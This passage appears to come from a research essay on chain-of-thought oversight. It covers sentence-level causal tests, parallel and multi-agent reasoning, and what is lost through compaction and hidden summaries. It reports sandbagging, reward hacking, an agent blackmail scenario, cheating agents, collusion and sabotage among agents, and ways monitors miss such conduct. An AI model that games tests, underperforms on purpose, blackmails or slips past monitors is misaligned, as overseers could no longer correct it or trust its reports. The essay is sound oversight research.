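These differences are noisy when they come from 30 runs on each side, as OpenAI's do. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then, so the score mostly reflected chance differences. To fix this, they used 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training, too few questions showed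 a real effect to make a score worth reporting, and the apparent decline went away.

In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model set to reason for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. This takes extra computation and sometimes sacrifices a little capability, which the company calls a "monitorability tax". Two large reinforcement learning runs did not clearly harm monitorability, although scores for some frontier models fell in 2026. Even in 2025, monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user too much.

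Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint or done "something sketchy" also helped, particularly when it had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the gain came from the reasoning it wrote before answering the follow-up question, and the answers alone helped less.

These results are encouraging for monitoring, within limits. The suite covers only properties that someone thought of in advance, in settings that a model may recognise as tests. A monitor can also score well without working out which line led to which. If "Let's hack" appears anywhere in a transcript, a monitor can flag it without knowing what prompted the phrase or what followed from it. Production order hardly matters for flagging, but it does matter to an investigator who has to explain the incident from the flagged transcript.

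### Finding the lines that mattered

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues changed written steps, as in the pens example, to see whether the answer would change too. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The written reasoning clearly mattered on one question, in which 30% of the fictional Huhulians own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers replaced the 24% in its reasoning with 20% and let it continue, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

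How much the models relied on their written reasoning varied by task. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, it differed from the answer given after the full reasoning less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models tended to rely on the text less. The improvement in accuracy from the text was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. On a set of logic questions, the text raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other set except the algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots removed all of its benefit to accuracy, unlike in the filler experiment that Schulz cites, while paraphrasing it reduced accuracy little.

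*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) repeats these tests across languages. Planted mistakes and paraphrases had more effect in lower-resource languages on knowledge questions, but the results on reasoning questions were mixed. The finding on knowledge questions, at least, fits the view that a model relies on its text when it would struggle without it.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, is more sceptical about what experiments on written reasoning can establish. Many of them change both the text and the amount of computation, so a difference in the answers could come from either. A clean test would hold the amount of computation fixed and change only the meaning of the text. Wang holds that reasoning happens mainly in the hidden vectors and that the text is a partial interface to it. The exceptions are tasks that force a model to write its steps down, and the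 case for monitoring rests on those same tasks.

Another weakness of editing by hand is that the model might never have written the new sentence at that point, so it may ignore the sentence or quickly write something that overrides it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often the models went through with the blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model regenerate the passage until it produced a sentence with the same meaning, and for some targets blackmail stopped altogether. Tests that corrupt the text by hand may therefore underestimate the influence of reasoning.

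Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid handwritten text altogether. To measure the influence of sentence $S_i$, they cut the transcript just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, and compare the answers with those from runs that kept $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\big].$$

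The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same, and grows as they differ more. Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. The sentences with the most influence, the *thought anchors*, were typically those that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Calculations had less influence, because once the model had chosen a plan it would usually do the same calculations anyway.

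In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so the model first gets 5 × 4 = 20. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The model notices the conflict with its earlier 20, checks its arithmetic and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. When the researchers blocked attention to sentence 12, where the model had decided to recheck the 20, sentence 66 was among the later sentences most affected, even though more than fifty sentences separate the two.

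When researchers remove an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may restate it a few lines later, which hides the idea's influence. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the reasoning until the idea no longer came back. In the blackmail scenario, the sentences about survival took only about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome.

None of this is ready for routine oversight. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence requires more than 14,000 for an average transcript. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes a shortcut in which small classifiers predict from the hidden vectors which sentences are important. The measurements are also rough. When Bogdan and colleagues compared links between sentences found by regenerating text with links found by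 blocking attention, the average correlation was only 0.20. Part of the reason is that regeneration also captures indirect influence, whereas blocking attention is meant to isolate direct influence.

### What human readers make of the order

An investigator with a printed transcript can't run any of these tests and has to judge by reading. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people do this. They split reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school-level maths problems into sentences. For a target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again, with randomness switched off. If the new version meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

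Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the reasoning up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. The target depended on exactly one of them, and participants also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, and the best scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending more time per question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most common answer was right 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3's.

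One of the questions helps explain why. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began a different sentence, about what it should find first. A sensible reader would instead pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model didn't need that restatement because the problem itself already gives the length of a sprint.

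The experiment is a harsh test of reading and may not be quite the right test for oversight. It counts a sentence as influential if deleting it changes what the model writes next, whether or not the answer changes. The deletions are artificial edits of the kind that Macar and colleagues distrust. Both models solved all of these problems, so they may not have needed the text much, and nobody asked the participants to look for misconduct. People might do better at spotting an agent's plan to change a test file. But Levy and colleagues did ask participants what led to what, as an investigator would, and the participants mostly answered by following the sense of the text, which misled them.

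Even in an ordinary transcript, reading order is an imperfect guide to causal order. In a text of 144 sentences, there are 20,592 possible ways for one sentence to influence another. Autoregressive generation rules out half of these, because a later sentence can't influence an earlier one. That leaves 10,296, and the text doesn't show which of them are real. The participants had no backward influences to rule out, since all four options came before the target.

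## Parallel reasoning: several lines at once

When a model writes a single line of reasoning, the user has to wait for each token in turn. Running several lines at the same time shortens the wait or allows more attempts at a hard problem, and on current hardware the extra lines add little time. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, found that a small model took less than twice as long to write 16 lines of reasoning as to write one line of the same length. Each line is still written from left to right, so the reader loses only the order between lines. How serious that loss is depends on what one line can use from another while both are being written, which differs across four designs.

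### Independent attempts

The simplest design has two stages, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) sets out formally. First the model generates $N$ outputs from the same prompt, each without access to the others. Then an aggregation function turns them into one, either by majority vote or with a separate scoring model. If five attempts at the pens problem end in 27, 27, 26, 27 and 30, a vote returns 27.

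In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the model first writes one seed line. The software then uses the model's confidence to find points worth exploring, and the other attempts branch off there. On three benchmarks, this performed about as well as ordinary parallel voting and used 7–30% fewer tokens.

*OPE* (2026) formalises another version, in which the model itself reads all the attempts and then writes the answer. An auditor who has the logged answers can recount a vote, but a written synthesis is new model output and may contain reasoning that appears in none of the attempts.

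### Forking and joining

A single model can also split its work partway through and bring the pieces back together. Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to do this in three stages:

1. *Map.* The model writes a goal and a short list of subtasks.
2. *Process.* The software starts a branch for each subtask. A branch can draw on the prompt, the plan and its own text, while a mask blocks attention to the other branches.
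3. *Reduce.* Once all the branches have ended, the model goes back to writing a single line, and this conclusion can draw on every branch in full.

In the pen example, the plan would list the boxes and the loose pens. One branch would write "4 × 6 = 24", another would write that there are three loose pens, and the conclusion would add the two numbers. A branch can fork again, so the structure may be several levels deep.

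Wen and colleagues built a model that starts every reasoning branch from the question and writes an answer that draws on all of them. By default, it stops the other branches when the first one finishes, so even a complete log will contain unfinished thoughts.

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, separates two reasons for forking. A branch is a *subtask* if the answer needs its result, and a *trial* if it is one of several competing attempts. Asked to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, a model might try 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 in one trial, which gives 21, and 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 in another, which gives 24. Parason copies the failed trials as well as the successful one into the text the model reads next.

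When the branches join, ParaThinker and Multiverse reuse the hidden vectors that the model computed over each branch instead of processing the text again. The premise that long reasoning has to pass through text still holds, because the model reads those vectors through attention, exactly as it reads earlier text in an ordinary transcript, so the same limit on information flow applies. The premise would fail if a system superposed several lines of reasoning in one vector and fed that vector back into the model's first layer, as some latent-reasoning designs do.

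### Writers that share unfinished text

Some systems let the lines influence one another while the model is still writing them. Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, run $N$ threads of one model together, and the next token of thread $n$ depends on everything that all the threads have written so far:

$$x^{(n)}_{k+1} = \text{Think}\big(I, X^{(1)}_k, \dots, X^{(N)}_k\big),$$

where $I$ is the prompt and $X^{(i)}_k$ the first $k$ tokens of thread $i$. A thread can change course in mid-sentence because another is further along with the same point.

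In their layout for data centres, anyone who reads from top to bottom will meet some causes after their effects. In one illustration, the first thread gets positions 110 to 169 and the second gets 170 to 219, and each step of generation fills one position in each thread. The token at position 111 can therefore draw on the token at position 170, which the model wrote one step earlier.

*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov et al., 2025) runs several instances of a model in parallel and gives each its own arrangement of the same text. With two instances, Alice and Bob, Alice's context holds the shared history, then Bob's unfinished paragraph, then Alice's own. Bob's context has the two unfinished paragraphs in the opposite order, so no single reading order is correct, even for the system. When either instance finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the shared history. The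 history is therefore in order of completion, and a paragraph may appear below one that was started later.

The writers do use each other's unfinished text. Rodionov and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the collaboration in pairs of transcripts on a scale from 1 to 6. Writers that could see only finished paragraphs scored clearly lower than writers that could see each new token, and independent writers did not collaborate at all. The ratings are one model's opinion of cooperation and don't show which words had an effect. Some words in these transcripts also come from the software rather than the model. After every thousand tokens, the software starts a randomly chosen writer's next paragraph with "Wait, am I doing redundant work?", which looks just like a spontaneous second thought.

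### Teams that exchange messages

In the fourth design, the lines are separate agents, each with its own context, that communicate through messages and shared files. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for software developers, describes a root agent that can start subagents, send them messages, wait for their replies and interrupt them. The root agent then writes the final answer. The guide's sample code shows the user only the root agent's text and logs the subagents' text. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a similar arrangement and another in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in the background and combines their results.

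These teams can be large. Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in one database and submitted their proofs to one code repository. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work.

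The notes do for such a team what a chain of thought does for one model. They hold intermediate results that later work builds on, and no agent's context contains all of them. A message is therefore part of the team's reasoning as well as communication. An agent that receives "lemma 12 is false as stated" will act on it without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a monitor that reads only the recipient's transcript can't check that reasoning either. The monitor also can't assume that the messages are benign, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents.

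Agent teams are the design most clearly in commercial use. OpenAI offers its version as a beta feature with all GPT-5.6 models, and its *GPT-6 Astra* guide also lists the feature. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* presents subagents as a way to speed up research, analysis and coding.

Google sells some form of parallel reasoning. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, announced a mode for AI Ultra subscribers that explores "multiple hypotheses simultaneously", which could mean either independent attempts or branches that a model joins. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* presents a version from February 2026. OpenAI's pro mode is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, it "aggregates the model work performed" to produce an answer, but that work may not be parallel.

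| Design | What a line can draw on while it grows | How the lines end | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | The prompt and its own text | A vote, a scorer's choice or a synthesis | Possibly Deep Think and pro mode |
| Fork and join | The prompt, the plan and its own text | A conclusion that draws on all branches | Research systems; possibly Deep Think |
| Shared unfinished text | Everything written so far in any line | An answer that draws on all lines | Research systems |
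| Agent teams | Its own context, messages and shared files | A lead agent or a program combines the results | OpenAI and Anthropic products |

### Some steps have no order

Engineers met the same difficulty decades ago in networks of computers, where no shared clock settles which of two events came first. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) answered it with a relation called "happened before", written $a \to b$. It holds in three cases:

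- $a$ comes before $b$ in the same process;
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt;
- a chain of such links leads from $a$ to $b$.

In Lamport's reading, $a \to b$ means that $a$ could have influenced $b$. If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, the two events are *concurrent*, even if they happen at different times. For example, a step at 9:00 and a step at 9:05 are concurrent if nothing could have carried information from the first to the second. The result is a *partial order*, which orders some pairs of events but not others.

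All four designs fit this scheme. A fork is a message from the plan to every branch, and a join is a message from every branch to the conclusion. When writers share unfinished text, each token is a message to all the other writers. Agent teams need more care because OpenAI's system can queue a message that the recipient reads only later. A useful log therefore records both when the sender wrote the message and when the recipient read it.

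Suppose two isolated threads take ten steps each, and somebody prints them as one transcript of twenty lines. Choosing which ten lines belong to the first thread fixes the whole page, so the number of layouts that keep both threads in order is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756.$$

All of these layouts are equally faithful to what happened, but a single transcript can show only one. If the first thread sends a message after its fifth step, and the second thread reads it before its sixth, 124,130 layouts remain, which is still most of them.

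A reader who takes the page at its word will see connections that could not exist. In one sequence of twenty steps, each step could influence any later one, which makes 190 possible influences. The other arrangements allow different numbers:

| Arrangement of the twenty steps | Possible influences of one step on another |
|---|---|
| One thread of twenty steps | 190 |
| Two isolated threads of ten | 90 |
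| The same two threads with the one message | 115 |
| Two writers at equal speed who can read each other's unfinished steps | 200 |

The last figure exceeds 190 because two steps in progress at the same moment can each influence the other. But when threads are isolated, their true structure rules out more influences than an ordinary transcript does. Flattening the threads into one page loses that advantage, because the reader then has 190 influences to consider, 100 of which are impossible.

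The agent that wrote down a password before opening the file containing it must have got the password elsewhere, as the order of the lines showed. If one subagent writes the password and another opens the file, the order of their transcripts on the page doesn't show whether the password came from the file. The investigator has to find out whether the second subagent could have passed it to the first through a message, a note or a shared file. If not, the first subagent got it elsewhere, even if the page shows the file being opened first.

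Two branches can contain the same idea even if no message passed between them, because the same model wrote both from the same prompt. The relation also does not show whether a step that could have influenced another actually did. Ordinary transcripts contain many steps that don't depend on the steps they follow. Yang and colleagues examined long chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found that over 98% of them contained stretches that could have run in parallel.

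### The branches that lost

Suppose a system makes eight attempts to repair a program. In five of them the model considers changing the test file, and in one it does. A scorer then picks an attempt in which the model never mentions changing the test file. The transcript of that attempt is complete, in order and perhaps entirely faithful, but someone who reads only that transcript won't learn what the model tried in the other seven.

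Discarded attempts may make up much of the reasoning on hard problems. For *Parason*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the parallelizable steps in ordinary reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Trials, or alternative attempts, accounted for 65.5% of these steps in DeepSeek-V4 and 76.1% in GPT-5.5, though for GPT-5.5 and the other closed models they had to count from summaries because the companies hide the original text. The shares depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Zhang and colleagues put trials at 68.5% on mathematics problems and 73.8% on the exam, while Yang and colleagues, who used different questions and counted different units, classed only about a fifth of its branches as such alternatives. On either count, a system that ran these steps in parallel and kept only the successful ones would discard a good deal of its reasoning.

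Selection also undermines experiments that test whether a line of reasoning mattered. Say 64 attempts vote, and option C wins by 40 to 24. If a researcher edits one of the 40 so that it ends in D, C still wins by 39 to 25. The same happens for each of the other 39, so every line in every transcript appears to have had no influence on the final answer, even though the attempts together determined it. To find the cause, the researcher would have to change many attempts together or find out what in the shared prompt led so many of them to C. If a scoring model made the choice, its scores are also part of the explanation and belong in the log.

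### Checking every branch

Reading all the branches avoids this loss but multiplies false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless branches, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with 64 branches is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

Out of 1,000 harmless runs, about 474 would need review, compared with 10 if each run had a single branch. To bring the false alarm rate for the whole run back down to 1%, the rate per branch would have to be about one in 6,400, and a monitor that raises so few alarms will usually miss more real misconduct.

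The monitor's errors are probably not independent across branches. *OPE* identifies overlapping information as a basic limit on how much parallel attempts add. If the branches resemble each other, a harmless phrase that triggers the monitor in one is likely to appear in others, so false alarms would cluster in fewer runs. The average stays at 0.64 alarms per run whatever the correlation, but the share of runs with at least one alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 64%. The drawback of correlation is that a monitor that misses a sign of misconduct in one branch will tend to miss it in similar ones.

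Parallelism is only part of the cause. A monitor that checked one very long transcript in 64 pieces would have the same problem. But parallel systems produce text faster, and monitoring a large team can produce many false alarms. In the Fermat experiment, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor later reviewed every action. With 1,000 agents and a false alarm rate of 1% per agent, almost every run would raise at least one false alarm, and the average would be ten.

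### What branches offer an overseer

In most of these systems the branches are ordinary text, so a developer can log them in full, label each with its parent, and record every message. The agents in the Fermat experiment could reach the shared database and the code repository only through a single gateway, which is a natural place to keep such a record. Outsiders can log less. For example, a company that builds on OpenAI's system can log the messages between its subagents but not the raw reasoning behind them, because the API doesn't return it.

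Several attempts at one task can also reveal something that a single attempt would not. When Zaman and Srivastava used a professor's opinion as the hint, the models were much more likely to mention it at least once across 16 transcripts than in a single one. A monitor of 16 independent attempts likewise has all 16 transcripts to check. For hints that the models hardly ever mentioned, the extra attempts would add little except more chances of a false alarm.

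Comparing branches can provide some causal evidence without extra runs. In normal use, a system like the one *Fork-Think with Confidence* describes starts many continuations from a shared beginning and records where each one ends, which is similar to how Bogdan and colleagues found thought anchors. If the branches from one fork mostly end in C and those from another mostly end in D, an investigator knows roughly where the choice was made. But the forks are placed where they suit the solver, so they may miss the sentence the investigator cares about.

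Nobody appears to have measured how faithful or monitorable parallel traces are, or how much of their content remains in a merged answer. The collaboration scores from Rodionov and colleagues measure something else, and results for ordinary transcripts can't be assumed to hold for parallel ones. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) proposes that every claim about oversight should name the property tested and the exact text examined. By that standard, a good score on 64 full branches would not be evidence about the paragraph that merges them. A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could give a hint to one of 16 branches, have one monitor read all the branches and another read only the merged answer, and compare how often each finds the hint.

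## Revised drafts: text that is overwritten, erased or summarised

Parallel systems lose reasoning when they keep one branch and drop the rest. A single line of reasoning can also lose text if the model or the software around it can change what is already written. In an *append-only record*, a correction is added after the mistake and both remain, whereas in an *editable document* the correction replaces the mistake.

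A model can only add to an ordinary chain of thought, so a step it abandons stays in the text. But the model may still revise a step without writing that it has. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the correction. A careful reader can at least spot the contradiction, because the 16 is still there.

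Append-only text is also tiring to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people checking reasoning traces for errors had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the text contained self-corrections and branches. Some complained that the text was too long and had no summary. Many readers would probably prefer the clean draft.

### A deleted line

Suppose a model has to say how many posts a 60-metre fence needs, with a post at each end and one every 6 metres. The right answer is 11. The final text reads:

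> The fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 6 metres.
> 60 ÷ 6 = 10.
> The fence needs 10 posts.

It looks like a familiar slip, counting the gaps instead of the posts. The version history suggests something else:

| Version | Change | Lines present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds line 1: "The fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 6 metres." | 1 |
| 2 | Adds line 2: "The answer file gives 10." | 1, 2 |
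| 3 | Adds line 3: "60 ÷ 6 = 10." | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Adds line 4: "The fence needs 10 posts." | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | Deletes line 2 | 1, 3, 4 |

In this hypothetical case, the answer file was wrong, and the model copied its figure and wrote a calculation to match it. An investigator who saw only the final text would report a careless mistake.

The history alone doesn't prove that the model copied the answer, however. It shows that line 2 was there when the model wrote lines 3 and 4, but a model that always confuses gaps with posts would have written the same two lines without it. To find out, the investigator can go back to version 2, remove line 2, block access to the file and let the model continue many times, then do the same with line 2 in place. Say the model answers 10 in 90% of the runs with the line and 15% of the runs without it. By the calculation that Bürger and colleagues used for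 patient records, at least (0.90 − 0.15)/0.90, or five sixths, of the wrong answers in the first set depend on the line. The deleted line is then missing evidence. If the rate is 90% either way, the final text explains the answer just as well without it. (The line would still show that the model had looked at the answers, which matters to a monitor looking for misconduct.)

Changing line 2 to "The answer file gives 12" is a stronger test, because a model is unlikely to produce 12 by chance. Both tests require the deleted line, so they can be run only if someone logged it.

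*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applies a related test to ordinary transcripts. The researchers cut a transcript at a step they had classed as confabulated and, for comparison, at a matched step elsewhere. Cuts at the confabulated steps more often left the final answer as good or better, which suggests that the answer was already fixed when the model wrote many of them. An investigator trying to explain the answer would lose little if such steps were deleted.

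### Ways to lose a draft

Systems differ in what they erase and in whether the model itself goes on using what replaces it.

| Process | What the next step draws on | What survives by default | What a reader of the final text may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking in a chain of thought | All the text so far, mistakes included | All of it | That the model wrote down every change of mind |
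| Draft, critique and rewrite | The latest draft and critique, sometimes earlier ones too | Often only the last draft | That the model reasoned this way from the start |
| Deletion of finished reasoning | The results of finished steps | The results | That the model reached them without any working |
| Insertion and deletion of tokens | The current text | The current text | That higher lines are older than lower ones |
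| Compaction of an agent's history | A summary, often with recent messages | The summary, unless someone saves the original | That whatever the summary omits never happened |
| Summary shown to the user | The raw reasoning | The summary, for the user | That the model worked from these sentences |

Self-Refine (2023) is an early example of a rewriting loop, in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) mentions it alongside Reflexion, another method of this period that uses verbal feedback. The critique often contains the reason for a change. For example, if the critique is "this paragraph admits that we skipped a test" and the next draft omits the paragraph, an investigator needs the critique to understand why.

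Other models edit single tokens. The Levenshtein Transformer, a 2019 design for translation and similar tasks, alternates between deleting tokens and inserting new ones. Each insertion shifts everything after it, so position 40 may hold a different word after the next edit. A usable log would have to give every token a permanent label and record when it appeared and disappeared. Diffusion models, which replace tokens in place, need a similar log.

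Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to erase reasoning they had finished with. The model writes special markers that divide its text into the context $C$, some thoughts $T$ and the answer $A$ that those thoughts produced. When it writes the closing marker, the software applies the rule

$$(C, T, A) \Rightarrow (C, A),$$

and the model continues from the shorter text. The steps can nest, like functions that call other functions in a program. The savings are large. On one kind of logic problem with ten variables, the longest text the model had to hold at once fell from 151,661 tokens to 649. A model with just 25 million parameters and room for 2,048 tokens solved 97% of its five-house Einstein puzzles, in which clues determine who lives where.

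PENCIL's software also recomputes the hidden vectors for $A$ after each deletion, because the text before $A$ has changed. The old vectors took in $T$ through attention, so keeping them could let the deleted thoughts influence later steps. After recomputation, $T$ can affect what follows only through the words of $A$. Long reasoning therefore still has to pass through text, and anyone who copies each token before it is deleted has a complete record of that text.

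Later methods keep a little more of the text or store it elsewhere. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) reduces each finished attempt to its main conclusion, while *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule with an external memory. A conclusion such as "this approach fails" keeps the model from repeating the attempt, but an overseer may want to know what the approach was.

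### What compaction drops

Commercial agents erase text in bulk. A long task can produce far more tokens than a model can take in at once. As the limit approaches, the software has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. *Compaction*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent writes each new summary $M_t$ from the previous summary $M_{t-1}$ and the history since then, $H_t$. $M_t$ becomes the agent's only record of $H_t$, and the next summary builds on it. If one summary leaves out a detail, later ones can't include it unless the agent finds it again, for example in a file. An investigator can't reconstruct the history from the summary either, because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same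 compacted text.

The best evidence on what gets lost comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to rebuild programs that they could run but whose source code they couldn't see. The task prompt set three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After a compaction, a rule stayed in the agent's context only if the summary restated it. An AI judge checked each summary for the three rules.

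The first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although few runs lasted that long. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The models omitted rules despite an explicit instruction in the summarising prompt to include constraints that should persist.

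Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given agents 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them according to one AI judge and 24.5% according to another.

| Kind of instruction | Share that the next summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An earlier test, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), gave a much worse result. According to Salle and colleagues, constraints like "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The test mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows.

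Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries leave out the rules because a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. Anthropic's default prompt asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", which is a sensible request for continuing the work but a poor one for auditing it.

If compaction drops a rule against downloading source code, a monitor that reads only the compacted context may see the agent download the code and have no reason to object. An investigator who reads the full archive may wrongly conclude that the agent knowingly broke the rule, when the rule was no longer in its context. The archive therefore has to record what was in the model's context at each step, as well as everything the model wrote.

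Compaction does not explain every failure in a run where it occurs. In the rebuilding task, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain how it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the rules being left out, since an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate them. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rule-breaking caused by deletion from rule-breaking that occurs when the rule is still in a long context but the model pays less attention to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a tool may have timed out, or the agent may have ignored evidence it still had. It uses paired runs of the same task to test whether keeping the lost detail changes the result.

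Salle and colleagues ran a comparison close to this test, in which they removed the agent's earlier reasoning before the model wrote its summary but kept the rest of the conversation and the tool calls. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as before. GPT-5.4's later work seems to have depended on something in its reasoning that was missing from the rest of the record. This evidence is only suggestive, because each setting covered three papers with two runs of each.

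Saving the full history to disk before each compaction did not improve the agents' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it. One possible explanation is that an agent has little reason to look for removed material if it doesn't know what was removed, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observes. An overseer still benefits from the saved copy even if the agent never opens it.

Customers can't read some compacted histories. According to OpenAI's guide to compaction, the item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable". Customers can keep their own copies of messages and tool results, but they can't check what the item preserved. A forum post, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation stating that the user's messages were kept word for word. That would at least protect the kind of instruction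 that Salle and colleagues saw disappear.

### Summaries that only the reader sees

Unlike a compacted history, the summary shown to users is something the model never reads. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide, describes a separate model that writes the summary, while the reasoning model continues from an encrypted copy of the full text. No setting returns the raw reasoning, and the newest models show no reasoning text by default. Because the summary plays no part in the computation, rewriting a sentence of it and rerunning the model would reveal nothing about what led to the answer.

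*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* warns that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but does not measure this. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that 9 of 18 Opus traces on competition mathematics stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that put the derivation before the answer would remove a possible sign of post-hoc rationalisation.

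The effect of summarising on monitors is less clear. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had monitors look for agents secretly completing side tasks (*Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026). Access to GPT-5's raw reasoning raised the catch rate by over 50 percentage points, while access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's summarised reasoning helped much less. Summarising may be part of the reason, but METR notes that monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. A clean test would give the same monitor raw and summarised reasoning from the same runs.

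Shortening a transcript need not harm monitoring. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, extracting the relevant material before judging it raised the detection of sabotage by 16.8 points over the next-best method in one setting. Those extracts were made for the monitor, whereas displayed summaries are made for the user and compacted histories for the agent. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Algaba and colleagues found that the value of summaries and full traces for predicting whether an answer was correct depended on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

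### Why developers hide the raw text

When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it said it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought", and also cited user experience, competitive advantage and being able to monitor the reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean stopping rivals from training on the text. The monitoring argument is that a company can leave the reasoning unpolished if users don't see it. OpenAI later found that strong training pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent.

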